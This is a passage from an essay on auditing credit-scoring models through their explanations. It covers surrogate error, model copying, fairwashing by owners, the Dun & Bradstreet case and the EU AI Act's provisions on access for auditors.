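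The size of the remaining error matters as much as the ranking of the methods. If the target's true group difference is 0.05 and the surrogate's is 0.02, the error is only 0.03, but an auditor who relied on the surrogate would miss more than half of the disparity. The measure also doesn't show which group is worse off, so an auditor would have to check the scores. It is better suited to choosing which models to examine further than to proving discrimination in court.

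Applicants can use a copy of the model to test their chances privately, but the copy is more likely to be wrong about applicants near the decision boundary, who have the most to gain from a private test.

### Secrecy and public scrutiny

Owners' fears of copying rest more on experiments than on known incidents. In the main studies, including Tramèr and colleagues' tests on commercial platforms, the researchers copied models they had set up themselves. These studies show that copying is possible, but they don't document anyone copying another company's deployed model through its explanations or measure how often copying happens. Thieves have little reason to publicise a success, and a private copy would be hard to discover.

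Owners could also use explanations to mislead. Zhao and colleagues mention fairwashing, in which an owner makes an unfair model look fair. Someone who receives a single explanation usually can't check it. In the Austrian case, the company sent the woman a score that suggested good credit, although the operator had refused her because of the company's assessment.

An auditor who pools explanations from many applicants can check whether any of them contradict a lender's other decisions. Suppose the lender tells one applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, but refuses another who earns exactly that and is otherwise identical. Either the explanation was wrong or the lender has changed its model. An auditor should make this check before training a surrogate on the explanations, because the surrogate would inherit their errors.

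In the Austrian case, Dun & Bradstreet argued that its trade secret allowed it to withhold any further information from the woman. Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to give counterfactuals to anyone affected by a decision, and to adopt terms of service that permit auditing. They left open who would pay for the auditing interfaces. Zhao and colleagues offer RECAST to auditors without live access.

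European law mostly relies on confidential access by public bodies. The Court of Justice wants authorities and courts to examine disputed trade secrets before deciding what an individual may see. Under the amended AI Act, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the market, so they don't need to reconstruct a model from the outside. That provision doesn't give journalists, campaigners or academic researchers the same power.

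Giving vetted auditors generous query access under a duty of confidentiality would meet many of the concerns on both sides. Auditors could test the real model and avoid a surrogate's mistakes, and competitors would gain nothing from the audit. But if the owner chooses the auditor, or the regulator lacks the staff to examine more than a few models, reconstruction from pooled explanations may be the only independent check available.
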